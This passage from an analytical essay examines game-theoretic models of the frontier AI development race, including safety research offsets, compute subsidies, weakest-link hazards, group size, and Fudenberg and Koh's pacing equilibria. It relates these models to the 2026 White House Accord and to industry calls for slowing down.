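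Something similar happens if safety research becomes more productive. When a month of it yields 25% more knowledge, the risk would fall to 63% if the developers kept their old speed, but they race a little harder and it falls only to 66%. Across the higher yields in the paper, racing harder cancels between 26% and 34% of the reduction in risk, so the developers are still safer than they were.

The 4.1% figure should be read with caution because the common rule behind it is close to a ban. With safety at its usual 5%, the rule alone lowers the risk to 5.8% by cutting capability research to 0.06% of compute and lengthening the takeoff from 18 months to 69. If the rule can delay arrival by at most 12 months, the risk is 47%. In these results, a compulsory safety share achieves most of the risk reduction of a one-year slowdown.

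The model probably overstates the offset too. The developers' payoffs don't depend on customers, so a developer with 25% of its compute in safety puts all the rest into capability research and none into serving customers. A real company needs revenue, so it would probably keep some chips for customers.

All of these figures are scenario inputs or results calculated from them, not estimates of what will happen. The 75% risk at full speed, the 18 months and the three developers are judgments from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The group also judged that the risk would fall to about 40% if outside assessors estimated each company's risk and the government capped it. The paper assumes that a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff would reduce the risk by the same amount, and this assumption determines how much a month of safety research lowers the risk. The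 figure of 0.36 above therefore depends on a judgment and an assumption, not on measurements. Surveys of AI researchers have produced median risks of 5% to 10%, far below the 75% and 25% that the paper works through.

The same reasoning applies to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the heads of six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. It provides for internal controls and outside auditors but sets no limit on speed. In the model, the accord can reduce the risk only through safety effort, and the developers offset part of that reduction.

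Jensen and colleagues study a related question, which is whether cheaper compute makes a race safer. Their developers buy compute and divide it between performance and safety. A developer's odds of not causing a disaster rise with its safety compute, to the power α, and fall with its performance, to the power θ. Performance rises with the compute spent on it, to the power β. If compute gets cheaper and a developer doubles both kinds of spending, its odds of staying safe change by a factor of

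2^(α − θβ).

Suppose α and β are both 0.5 and the odds start at 9 to 1. If θ is 0.5, so that better systems are only slightly harder to make safe, the odds improve to about 10.7 to 1. If θ is 1.5, they worsen to about 7.6 to 1. For identical developers, cheaper compute makes the race more dangerous when θ is greater than α/β. This result doesn't cover subsidies that pay only for safety work. It was tested by solving the model at many parameter values, but it was not proved.

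Who gets the cheap compute matters as well. A large enough subsidy to one developer pushes the chance of disaster toward zero, because its rivals can no longer compete and it has room to be careful. A small subsidy to the slightly more cautious of two developers often makes the race less safe, because the other takes more risks to keep up. For the subsidy to make the race safer, either it or the difference in caution has to be large.

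Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, look at states that may deploy a technology before learning how to minimize its risks. They conclude that when the two sides are only moderately adversarial, or the lagging state is not very capable, the lagging state uses a risky technology only if it catches up with the leader. If that is right, sharing safety findings with a lagging state is better than sharing anything that helps it catch up, although the two are hard to separate.

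### Carbon removal and artificial volcanoes

Carbon removal, the expensive technology B in Barrett and Dannenberg's model, is the simplest way for climate policy to move the world further from the danger threshold without changing the threshold itself. AI has no good equivalent, because a developer can withdraw a model but can't remove what its rivals have learned about building one.

Climate engineering is closer to safety research, because it is meant to make a given amount of carbon dioxide less harmful. The best-known version, described in *Climate Games* (Andrews, Delton and Kline, 2024), is to spray sulfur compounds high into the atmosphere to reflect sunlight, as volcanoes do. After Mount Tambora erupted in 1815, global temperatures fell by about half a degree Celsius, but they were back to normal by 1819. So the effect wears off unless somebody keeps spraying, whereas safety knowledge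 in the takeoff model is permanent.

People make the offset argument about the climate too. Many experts worry that even talking about climate engineering will make people think a cheap solution is available and do less to cut emissions. The company Make Sunsets, which made a small unauthorized attempt in 2022, already sells "cooling credits" to pay for larger ones.

Andrews and colleagues also describe a version of the collective-risk game in which the cost of averting disaster stays low if the players limit their simulated emissions and rises steeply if they don't. Developers face a similar situation, since the further they have advanced, the more safety work they need before the next step.

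### When the threshold moves closer

A danger point can also turn out to be nearer than everyone thought. In *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, Hurlstone, White and Newell tested how groups react to that news. They put 750 people into groups of five and gave each player 40 tokens to contribute or keep over ten rounds. If a group's contributions fell short of the threshold, its members lost 90% of their remaining tokens. The experimenters moved the threshold, and players had no way to change it.

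Some groups started with a threshold anywhere between 50 and 150 tokens. Halfway through, some of them learned that it now lay between 135 and 165, and the others that it lay between 145 and 155. They responded by contributing more, and in the last five rounds they contributed more than groups that had faced a range of 100 to 200 from the start. But only 28% of the groups given the wider new range and 36% of those given the narrower one reached 150 tokens in total, compared with 28% of the groups that had faced the 100 to 200 range throughout.

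Timing explains part of this. Five players can contribute at most 100 tokens in five rounds. If a group had contributed 50 by halfway, which is sensible for a threshold of about 100, it could reach 150 only if every player contributed the maximum in every remaining round.

The groups that knew the exact threshold give another reason for concern. All of them reached the target when it was 100 tokens, but only 64% did when it was 150. The loss in this game is 90% of whatever the players still have, so the more they must contribute to be safe, the less they have left to protect. At a target of 100, a player who contributes a fair share keeps 20 tokens, compared with 4 if the group fails because that player contributed nothing. At a target of 150, the player keeps 10 tokens, compared with 4. In Barrett and Dannenberg's formula, the loss is a fixed sum, so a higher target does not by itself make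 free riding more tempting.

A warning like this would be worse for developers that had used their safety gains to move faster. They would be further up the capability index when it came and would have less time to respond, and by then a pause might only prolong the danger.

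## A few developers, and a danger set by the leader

News that the danger point is closer than expected matters most to the developer nearest to it. The climate game has no such player because only the group's total contribution counts. A group can still reach its target if one member pays nothing and the others pay a little more.

Suppose that five countries emit 10 units each, and four of them halve their emissions. The total falls by 20 units, which is four-fifths of the cut if all five had halved theirs. Suppose instead that five developers have systems at a capability of 5 and plan to reach 10 by the end of the year. If four of them drop their plans, the most advanced system in the world still reaches 10.

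| | All go ahead | Four of five hold back | All five hold back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total emissions | 50 | 30 | 25 |
| Capability of the most advanced system | 10 | 10 | 5 |

If the danger depends only on the most advanced system, restraint by all but one developer does not reduce it. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) compares AI with the atomic bomb, which some physicists feared would set off a chain reaction in the atmosphere. According to Albert Speer, the German armaments minister, the same fear contributed to Hitler's decision not to pursue a bomb. Germany's restraint would not have protected anyone if the American test had ignited the atmosphere.

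Models of AI competition differ on whether the leader alone sets the danger. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the hazard depends on the higher of two firms' capabilities, so the firm behind adds no danger until it catches up. In the race model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, only the winner's precautions affect the risk. But in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, every developer's systems add to a total hazard, as emissions do, and a developer that stops removes its own contribution.

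The danger probably depends on the developers behind the leader as well as the leader, though their systems become dangerous later. A system that can help someone make a biological weapon is dangerous even if a better one exists.

### The players at the end of 2026

Few organizations can build a system at or near the frontier. Five American developers signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026: Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's xAI. The sixth signatory, Nvidia, mainly sells the chips that the others need. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that representatives of all six met Trump administration officials on December 3.

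Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba did not sign. The competition therefore involves two governments as well as the companies, and the American government limits which chips the Chinese companies can buy or rent. Training a frontier model takes so many advanced chips that newcomers cannot easily join.

Some Chinese developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone with enough chips can run them. These open-weight models trail the best closed ones. If the danger depends on the most advanced system, this lag limits what the leaders can achieve by pausing together. If the best developer outside the agreement is six months behind and keeps its pace, a twelve-month pause by the leaders holds the frontier still for only six months. The outsider then advances it and is six months ahead when the pause ends.

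By comparison, nearly 200 countries have joined the UN climate convention. The difference is smaller than it looks, because China, the United States, India and the European Union produce more than half of the world's carbon dioxide emissions. Still, the number of AI developers is closer to the two to ten people in a laboratory group than to the number of parties to a climate treaty.

### Why small groups can keep an agreement

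The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that only a small group can cooperate fully without anyone to enforce the agreement. *A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett, 1998) proved this formally for treaties and found that how small the group must be depends on the problem.

In his model, cooperating costs a country c, and each country that cooperates gives every country, including itself, a benefit. In the simplest case, this benefit is the same for all countries and is called d. The others can deter a country from leaving a treaty only by threatening to stop cooperating. The threat is credible only if they would not do better to keep cooperating without the country that left.

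Suppose cooperating costs a country €15 and gives every country, itself included, €10. If two countries cooperate, each earns €20 − €15 = €5. If one of them leaves, the other would lose €5 by continuing, so it stops too, and the one that left earns nothing. If three countries cooperate, each earns €15. If one of them leaves, the other two still earn €5 each by continuing, so they do. The one that left then earns €20 instead of €15, so a treaty among all three fails.

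In general, full cooperation is worthwhile if N·d is greater than c, and the threat is credible if (N − 1)·d is no greater than c. Both hold only when N is between c/d and c/d + 1. For example, with a cost c of €15, a treaty among 200 countries holds if the benefit d is 7.53 cents, but each country pays €15 to end up 6 cents better off. Barrett concludes that all the world's countries can sustain full cooperation only when they have little to gain from it.

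The North Pacific Fur Seal Treaty, which involves just four countries, fits this pattern. *International environmental agreements reconsidered*, a study for the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, counts it as a success. In the study's simulation of a biodiversity treaty, at most 3 countries can sustain full cooperation when the gains from it are large, compared with 71 when the gains are close to zero.

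But the result is not general. Karp and Simon (2012) point out that it came from examples with particular cost and benefit curves, and they identify conditions under which many countries can cooperate even when the gains are large.

Research on the collective-risk game also suggests that small groups cooperate more easily. Santos and Pacheco (2011), in *Risk of collective failure provides an escape from the tragedy of the commons*, modeled a population whose members copy successful strategies, and found that cooperation is most likely in small groups facing a high risk. In the simulations in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma*, smaller groups started contributing at a lower risk than larger ones. Barrett and Dannenberg's dividing line, however, does not depend on the number of countries.

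Santos and Pacheco recommend many local agreements over a single global one. AI developers can't follow this advice if the leader determines how great the danger is, because an agreement among three of them does not protect them from a fourth.

This dependence on everyone also has an advantage. In Barrett's example with three countries, a country gains by leaving because the other two keep cooperating. If one developer's racing makes everyone else's restraint useless, the others have no reason to continue it. Their threat to resume racing is then credible no matter how many of them there are, and the developer that leaves can't free-ride on their restraint. Economists call this a weakest-link problem, because the least careful player determines how safe everyone is. Polborn cites a 1983 result by Jack Hirshleifer that people provide considerably more of a public good when it has this form.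 With AI, however, the developer that leaves may still win a prize.

### Whether more rivals make the race more dangerous

In Polborn's model, several players develop the same technology, and each chooses how loosely to restrict its system. A looser system is stronger in the contest for the prize. If the loosest system exceeds some unknown level of looseness, the technology causes a catastrophe for everyone.

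A player with tighter restrictions than some rival can loosen them a little without adding danger, and this improves its odds of winning. So in equilibrium all players' restrictions are equally loose, and the player that values winning most determines how much restraint is possible. If everyone else has dropped all restrictions, a player that keeps its own lowers its odds of winning without making anyone safer, so a race with no restrictions is always an equilibrium too.

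Polborn finds, surprisingly, that two players are the worst case. When a developer has many rivals, a slightly stronger system is less likely to beat all of them, while a catastrophe would harm the developer just as much.

In his example where the risk rises steadily with looseness, a single developer would take no risk if a catastrophe were ten times as bad as winning is good. If, in addition, a system 10% stronger than its only rival wins 57% of the time, the safest equilibrium carries a 6.7% risk of catastrophe with two developers, 6.1% with three and 2.6% with ten. These figures come from a formula that checks only whether a developer would gain from a small step ahead. With ten developers, a big leap is worthwhile even when a small step isn't, and allowing for leaps raises the 2.6% to about 3.4%, which is still about half the risk with two.

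The risk depends far more on how much a lead raises the chance of winning than on the number of rivals. If a 10% stronger system wins 95% of the time instead of 57%, the risk with two developers rises from 6.7% to 42%.

A year later, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) found in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* that a race with more firms is more dangerous. In their model, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety, and splitting the same total among more firms shifts some resources from safety to speed. For example, three firms with 30 units each might put half into speed, for a total of 45 units on speed and 45 on safety. Six firms with 15 units each might put two-thirds into speed, for a total of 60 units on speed and 30 on safety.

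They also find a critical number of firms. Below it, reaching AGI has a positive expected value for the firms. Above it, the expected value is negative, but they race anyway. Here is an invented example. Winning is worth 10, losing 0 and doom −90, and the risk of doom is 6% with two firms, 9% with three and 12% with four:

| Firms | Risk of doom | Expected value of reaching AGI first | Expected value if a rival does |
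|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6% | +4 | −5.4 |
| 3 | 9% | +1 | −8.1 |
| 4 | 12% | −2 | −10.8 |

The critical number of firms here is between three and four. With four firms, each would prefer that nobody built AGI, but a payoff of −2 is better than −10.8, so each tries to be first, as in Tan's suicide region.

Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI closer, but its effect on the risk of doom reverses at the critical number of firms. In an article by the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where she teaches, Dziuda says that with few firms, more resources can make AGI safer because each firm can afford both speed and safety. She suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain.

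The two papers disagree partly because they make different assumptions about newcomers. In the earlier one, the only downside of safety is a weaker system, and a newcomer makes a small lead less valuable. In the later one, a newcomer also takes a share of a fixed pool of resources. The later assumption seems more realistic for the next year or two, when the supply of advanced chips is more or less fixed, but a newcomer with its own money could also increase that supply.

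In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the race gets worse as developers join, even though each brings its own chips. Two developers put 11% of their compute into capability research, three put in 50%, and four or five put in 95%, the most the model allows. The probability of catastrophe rises from 53% to 75% and then 81%. These figures assume that developers moving at a given speed create the same total hazard however many there are. If each newcomer adds its own hazard instead, the incentive from the prize is strongest with three developers and weakens after that, but the total risk still rises with every newcomer up to five, the largest number modeled.

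So a small group can more easily keep an agreement, and in two of the three models it also races less hard without one. In two of the models, competition between just two developers is already dangerous, and in Polborn's it is the worst case.

### Why three developers finish in 18 months instead of 69

The same paper breaks down the reasons for racing. Its common rule sets the same research share for all three developers, chosen to maximize their joint payoff, and stretches the takeoff from 18 months to 69. One developer's choice about whether to finish a month later shows where the difference comes from.

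Finishing a month earlier raises a developer's payoff by 0.25%, because money now is worth more than money later. It also improves the developer's chance of winning the commercial prize. A one-month lead multiplies its odds against each rival by about 1.08, and a one-year lead by 2.5, so a developer a year ahead of two rivals who are level with each other wins 55% of the time instead of a third. The prize makes up half of what the industry stands to gain, so the better odds from finishing a month earlier add another 2.5%, for a total of 2.75%.

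But if all three developers sped up by a month, the total hazard would rise by some amount V. A developer that speeds up alone adds a third of that. This extra hazard threatens all three, but the developer counts only the loss to itself. It therefore slows down only if V/3 is more than 2.75%, or V is more than about 8.3%.

Under the common rule, all three arrive together and one of them wins the prize whatever the speed, so the prize gives no reason to hurry. The rule also counts the whole hazard. It slows everyone down as soon as V is more than 0.25%, a hurdle 33 times lower. For N developers, the hurdle in the race is

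N·r + κ·(N − 1)·π,

where r is the 0.25%, κ (0.075) measures how much a head start improves the odds, and π (one half) is the prize's share of the industry's value. With three developers, that is 0.75% + 7.5%.

Two forces therefore separate the race from the common rule. One is the harm that each developer does to the others and ignores, which is the same reason that countries burn too much coal. The other is the contest for the prize, which has no counterpart in the climate game. The paper removes each in turn:

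| What drives the developers, besides impatience | Compute for capability research | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both forces (the race) | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Ignored harm only | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Contest only | 3.1% | about 37 months | 33% |
| Neither (the common rule) | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The 37 months follow from the paper's formula for arrival dates, and the other figures are its results.

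How much each force explains depends on which one is removed first. Removing the contest first lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap between the race and the common rule and leaves 9% for the ignored harm. Removing the ignored harm first lowers the probability to 33%, which closes 61% of the gap and leaves 39% for the contest. Averaged over both orders, the contest explains 65% of the gap.

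The order matters because the forces multiply. Counting only a third of the hazard has the same effect as tripling every private reason to hurry. Without the contest, impatience is the only such reason, and tripling it raises it from 0.25% to 0.75%. With the contest, the reasons total 2.75%, and tripling them gives 8.3%. Neither force alone comes close to producing a race at 50%.

The split also depends on how dangerous the race is. If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, removing the contest closes 69% of the gap if it is done first and 20% if it is done second. The average is 44%, so the ignored harm accounts for more than half of the gap.

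The contest's share is large partly because of the paper's method, which assumes that racing developers put 50% of their compute into capability research and sets the contest's strength to match that figure. The contest therefore accounts for whatever impatience and ignored harm cannot explain. If the prize were half as large a share of the industry's value and the rest stayed the same, developers would put only 8% of their compute into research. The gap would be smaller, but removing the contest first would still close 86% of it.

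If the risk is below about 12%, impatience and ignored harm are enough to push developers past the 50% that the paper assumes, even without a contest. Surveys of AI researchers give median risks of 5% to 10%, although they do not assume a fast takeoff, which should raise the risk. If the researchers are about right, developers could race without any prize, for much the same reason that countries fail to cut emissions. The prize is the main explanation only if one thinks the race is very dangerous.

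### Slowing down alone and publishing everything

If one of the three developers cuts its capability research to the 0.06% that the common rule would set, the other two cut theirs only from 50% to 35%. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction the common rule would bring.

Most of that reduction comes from the restrained developer's own systems. If its rivals had not slowed at all, the probability would still have fallen to about 61%, because nearly a third of the hazard would have disappeared. This assumes that the developers' hazards add up. If only the most advanced system counted, the benefit would come only from the two rivals slowing down. A partial slowdown does no better. If one developer alone cuts its research to 10%, the risk falls to 68%, compared with 52% if all three do.

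The paper's more unexpected result is that full open source would lead developers to choose the same total amount of research as under the common rule, without anyone enforcing it. If every developer published all its capability findings immediately, they would all work from one shared frontier, and nobody could get ahead. Each developer's research would also move everyone's frontier, so a developer that sped up would add to the whole hazard in the same proportion as it brought the shared arrival date forward. Ignoring the harm to others would therefore no longer favor speed.

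Real open-source releases are far from this ideal. A developer that publishes after three months keeps a three-month head start, and one that keeps some of its research private has a reason to speed up again. Published findings also reach rivals abroad, which the model leaves out. The model also assumes that sharing the frontier doesn't make it more dangerous, although publishing a dangerous capability makes it available to anyone who wants to misuse it. And the result holds only if everyone publishes, because a developer that publishes while its rivals keep their findings secret helps them overtake it.

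### The White House Accord

The agreement that the American developers did sign, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, dated September 29, 2026, does not cover speed or publication. It asks each company for internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they are aligned, an internal team that checks those controls, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee to oversee the results. The companies also promised to meet regularly to set safety standards. The text sets no penalties, though it says that turning the steps into law may make sense over time. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

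At the December meeting, the companies agreed to have an internal team and an outside auditor by December 31, 2026, and minimum standards for their controls by January 31, 2027, according to CNA. They will also aim to have their board committees review compliance by the January date. Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* (2026) reports that they agreed to coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group.

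In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the Accord does not slow the race, because each developer can still choose how much compute goes to capability research and gains as much as before from hurrying. Besides encouraging more safety work, the audits might help in ways the model doesn't include, such as catching a dangerous system before release. Making the four steps law would require the companies to follow them but still wouldn't limit speed.

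A promise about speed would not last without enforcement, because each developer would gain by speeding up again from the pace set by the common rule. The Accord has nothing like the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions to deter that.

American developers have one advantage over countries. As Barrett points out, firms can write their cooperation into a contract, which courts will enforce if it is legal, while no court can make a country join a treaty. But competitors that agree to slow down together may break antitrust law, and the paper notes that even the Accord's regular meetings on standards may raise antitrust concerns. Congress could remove this obstacle by exempting safety agreements from antitrust law or by limiting the speed of development itself. Such a limit would bind only companies under American law, so the United States would still need an agreement with China that neither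 country could enforce in court.

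## When rivals slow down out of self-interest

Developers might slow down without a contract or a court to make them, if each finds it in its own interest. Several of their leaders said in 2026 that they wanted to, provided the others did too. On a panel in Davos in January, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said that a somewhat slower pace would be better for society but would take coordination, and Amodei agreed. In June, Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call for a global mechanism for pausing together, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Within days, OpenAI proposed an international organization that could slow frontier development when needed, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*.

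In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research. The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic. The statement says every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow".

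In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) explained why he had changed his mind about slowing down. He thought a pause made little sense in 2023 because researchers could learn little about the dangers from the weak models of the time. They can learn a great deal from current models, and he believes that an extra year or two of alignment work before models reach critical levels of capability would greatly reduce the risk. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, which makes a slowdown easier to check but doesn't require one. The other two steps, which would limit speed, depend on other companies and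 governments.

The replies came quickly, and within nine hours the four biggest developers had endorsed a slower pace, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also promised to accept outside evaluators and wrote the next day that the companies did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption, as The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* reports. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns xAI, wrote "Dario is right."

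Critics suspected a different kind of self-interest, a wish to gain an advantage over competitors. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive asked everyone to slow down. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) describes the plan as a classic case of raising rivals' costs, in which a company accepts a burden and then asks governments to impose it on its competitors. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* adds that only large, established companies could easily afford the new rules. The suspicion is reasonable, because a slowdown that benefits everyone who takes part looks a lot like a cartel, although one that benefited nobody would not last.

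Antitrust law is another obstacle to an agreement on pace. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide from the law firm Holland & Knight, warns that existing exemptions give only partial protection. Rivals may not need an agreement if each prefers to slow down given what the others are doing.

### Two speeds and a moving safety level

Fudenberg and Koh wrote their model in response to these calls, to find out when profit-maximizing firms would pace themselves without government intervention. Two firms each choose a speed at every moment, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). A firm's capability is the sum of its past speeds. The safety level rises at a constant rate g, between 0 and 1, so a racing firm's capability grows faster than the safety level, while a firm moving at speed g matches its growth.

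Until a disaster happens, each firm earns profit at the rate

exp(α × own capability − β × rival's capability),

where α is greater than β. Suppose that α is 2 and β is 1, and both firms advance by 0.1. A firm's own progress raises its profit by about 22% and its rival's progress lowers it by about 10%, which leaves a gain of about 11%. Progress therefore pays even when both firms make it, and a lead pays for as long as it lasts. There is no finishing line and no final prize.

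Fudenberg and Koh compare two ways of playing. In the first, both firms race forever. In the second, a firm that is behind races until it catches up, and the leader responds in whatever way is best for itself. If the lead is small and the frontier is not far above the safety level, the leader usually does best to stop or move at speed g until the follower catches up. Once both firms are at the safety level, they move at speed g.

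The hazard may rise as the leader pulls away from safety, so Fudenberg and Koh summarize it in one number, the effective hazard λ. It is the constant hazard that would make racing from the safety level exactly as valuable as it is under the real, changing hazard. Their theorem compares λ with two cutoffs:

| Effective hazard | What can be an equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Only racing |
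| From (1 − g)(α − β) to (1 − g)α | Racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Only pacing |

The lower cutoff is the growth that both firms give up by pacing. Their profits grow at α − β when they race and at g(α − β) when they pace. A hazard reduces expected profits as a discount rate does, so pacing together is better than racing together if the hazard is larger than the lost growth. If the hazard is smaller, either firm can stop pacing and be sure of earning at least what it would if both raced, whatever the other does. When firms also discount the future heavily enough, no threats or promises can change this outcome.

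The upper cutoff applies to a leader whose rival will race no matter what. The rival's progress hurts the leader equally whether or not the leader slows down, so by slowing down the leader gives up the full (1 − g)α of its own growth. It slows down only if the hazard is larger than that.

The gap between the two cutoffs is (1 − g)β, which is what a firm gains when its rival slows down too. If a rival's progress did no harm, β would be zero and the middle region would disappear. Each firm would then either slow down on its own or not slow down at all.

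### The leader's choice in numbers

Fudenberg and Koh's example has α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, so the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.0. The effective hazard, 0.9, lies between them. These are rates per unit of time, and the unit can be any length. If the unit is ten years, the cutoffs are 5% and 10% a year, the effective hazard is 9% a year, and the firms discount future profits at 30% a year.

The leader starts exactly at the safety level and leads the follower by 0.1, or one year of racing. If the follower races forever and the leader races too, profits grow by 10% a year until a disaster occurs, and the leader's expected total profit is 0.3448 in the model's units, or about 3.45 years of its current profit.

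If the leader slows to the speed of safety instead, its own progress adds 10% a year to its profit and the follower's racing takes 10% away. Its profit therefore stays constant, which would be worth 3.33 years' profit if it lasted forever. After two years, though, the follower has caught up and is still racing, so the leader has to race without its lead. Its expected total is a weighted average of 3.33 and the 3.45 it gets from racing without a lead, or about 3.40 years' profit. The leader loses more by giving up its lead than it gains from two safe years.

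Now suppose that the follower will pace once it catches up. From that point on, both firms' profits grow by 5% a year with no risk, which is worth 4 years' profit instead of 3.45. By the model's formulas, the same two years of waiting now leave the leader with 0.3699:

| | Follower paces after catching up | Follower races forever |
|---|---|---|
| Leader slows down | 0.3699 | 0.3396 |
| Leader races | 0.3448 | 0.3448 |

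The leader's best choice therefore depends entirely on what it expects the follower to do two years later.

The leader's restraint depends on the follower racing to catch up. Until then, the leader's profit doesn't grow, so a slower follower would make waiting cost the leader more, and the leader might stop waiting. Catching up is also very profitable for the follower. In the example, the leader's restraint raises its own expected profits by about 7% and the follower's by about 36%.

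A leader with a bigger lead has to wait longer and has less to gain. By the same formulas, it waits only if its lead is smaller than about 0.29, or 2.9 years of racing, and otherwise races for good. Two firms that are tied will wait for safety to catch up only if they start less than about 0.65 above the safety level. Beyond that, the wait would be so long and dangerous that they would rather take their profits while they can.

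### Faster safety research

Faster safety progress favors pacing, because a firm that keeps to the speed of safety then gives up less growth. It also makes racing less dangerous, because the gap between the racers and the safety level grows more slowly, but Fudenberg and Koh prove that this never outweighs the first effect. In the example, racing is an equilibrium when safety advances at half of full speed, but stops being one at about two-thirds.

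In other cases, speeding up safety never eliminates the racing equilibrium. The hazard in the example rises in proportion to the frontier's distance above the safety level, with a slope of about 6.4. If the slope were 3, racing would remain an equilibrium however close safety came to full speed. When safety moves almost as fast as the racers, racing gains a firm very little growth but also adds very little danger, so the danger never outweighs the growth. This result depends on the hazard starting at zero and rising gradually. If the hazard jumps to a fixed level as soon as the frontier passes the safety level, both cutoffs shrink toward zero as safety speeds up, and pacing eventually becomes the only equilibrium.

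Safety research can make restraint possible, but it doesn't guarantee that developers will slow down, because a developer that expects its rival to race may still be better off racing.

### The threat of renewed racing

The firms in the example respond only to their current positions. Firms that also remember the past can make a simpler bargain, in which both pace until one breaks away, after which both race forever. Fudenberg and Koh show that this threat sustains pacing exactly when pacing together is worth more to each firm than racing together. If the hazard is a constant 0.9, for example, breaking away reduces a firm's expected profits from 0.4 to 0.3448, or by about 14%.

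The threat has to be credible, and it is as long as the hazard never exceeds the upper cutoff, because a firm whose rival races does best to race as well. Above that cutoff, a firm would rather slow down than retaliate, but there the firms pace even without the threat. The bargain also assumes that each firm sees at once when the other speeds up. Fudenberg and Koh show that the bargain is harder to sustain if developers can hide new models.

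When one firm pauses, its rival still has a reason to be careful, because a disaster would end the rival's profits too. Fudenberg and Koh use this shared fear to derive an upper limit on the probability of disaster by any given date. The limit holds if safety moves at more than half of full speed and firms discount the future heavily enough.

### What the climate dividing line has in common with this

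The middle region resembles the climate game with a narrow range of thresholds. If both firms expect a race, they will race, although both would earn more by slowing down.

Axios described the developers' situation as a classic prisoner's dilemma, because any company that slows down alone risks defeat. But the leader in the example also loses by slowing down alone, earning 0.3396 instead of 0.3448, and it is not in a prisoner's dilemma. It would slow down if it trusted the follower to pace later, whereas a developer in a prisoner's dilemma would keep racing even if it were confident that the others would slow down. A developer that says it can't slow down alone could therefore be in either game, and the July statement does not show which.

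In the middle region, talk can help, as it did in the climate experiments with a known target. John Schulman, an AI scientist who signed *Pacing the Frontier*, commented that it "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". Players in a stag hunt lack common knowledge, which means that everyone knows something and knows that the others know it too. When the hazard is below the lower cutoff, though, public support for pacing helps as little as pledges did among the students who faced the widest range of thresholds.

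In Barrett and Dannenberg's model, doing nothing is always an equilibrium, even when the threshold is certain, because no country can prevent the catastrophe alone. In Fudenberg and Koh's, a leading developer can keep the frontier safe by itself for as long as its lead lasts, so there is a third region in which pacing is the only equilibrium.

A second difference is what enforces cooperation. In the climate model, the threat of catastrophe enforces it, so cooperation breaks down when the threshold is uncertain. Fudenberg and Koh's example has no such threshold. Moving slightly above the safety level adds almost no danger, but the firms can still keep to a slower pace because a firm that speeds up makes its rival speed up too. If this is right, uncertainty about where the danger lies is less of an obstacle for developers than for countries in the climate game, provided that developers can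 see each other's speed.

### Testing the assumptions

The firms in the model can't speed up safety work, whereas Amodei wants developers to use the extra time for it. By the end of November, Anthropic had moved dozens of engineers from capabilities work to safety, security and monitoring, and was moving more than 100 others, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). If slowing down raises g in this way, restraint is easier than the model implies, though free-riding on safety research would offset some of that.

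The assumption of two firms is harder to defend. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's second essay on pacing, in which he wrote that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Such small leads suit the two-firm model, because a leader does not have to wait long. At g = 0.5, a follower six months behind catches up in a year. But once it catches up, it has to pace too, and so does everyone else near the frontier. If one developer races regardless, all the others are in the right-hand column of the table, where slowing down loses.

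Fudenberg and Koh suggest their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. They don't model three or more players. Amodei seems to doubt that everyone would hold back voluntarily. In September he favored regulation because it also covers companies that won't cooperate, and in November he wrote that only a law could ensure widespread compliance.

If profits are the only stake, the conditions for restraint are very strict. Suppose that both firms' profits would grow by 60% a year if they raced, and that the safe pace is half of full speed. Slowing to that pace would lower growth by 30 percentage points a year, so it would be worthwhile only if the hazard from racing exceeded 0.3 a year, or about a 26% chance of disaster in the first year. The median risks in surveys of AI researchers are far lower, and they don't refer to a single year. At such growth rates,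 two companies that cared only about profit would race.

People who run AI companies would lose more than profits in a catastrophe. Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint gets easier if firms also count the harm to society. In a simple extension of their formula, a firm that considers a disaster ten times as bad as losing its future profits counts each unit of hazard ten times, so the hazard required for restraint falls from 0.3 to 0.03 a year. Whether developers can restrain themselves may depend more on this multiple than on anything else in the model.

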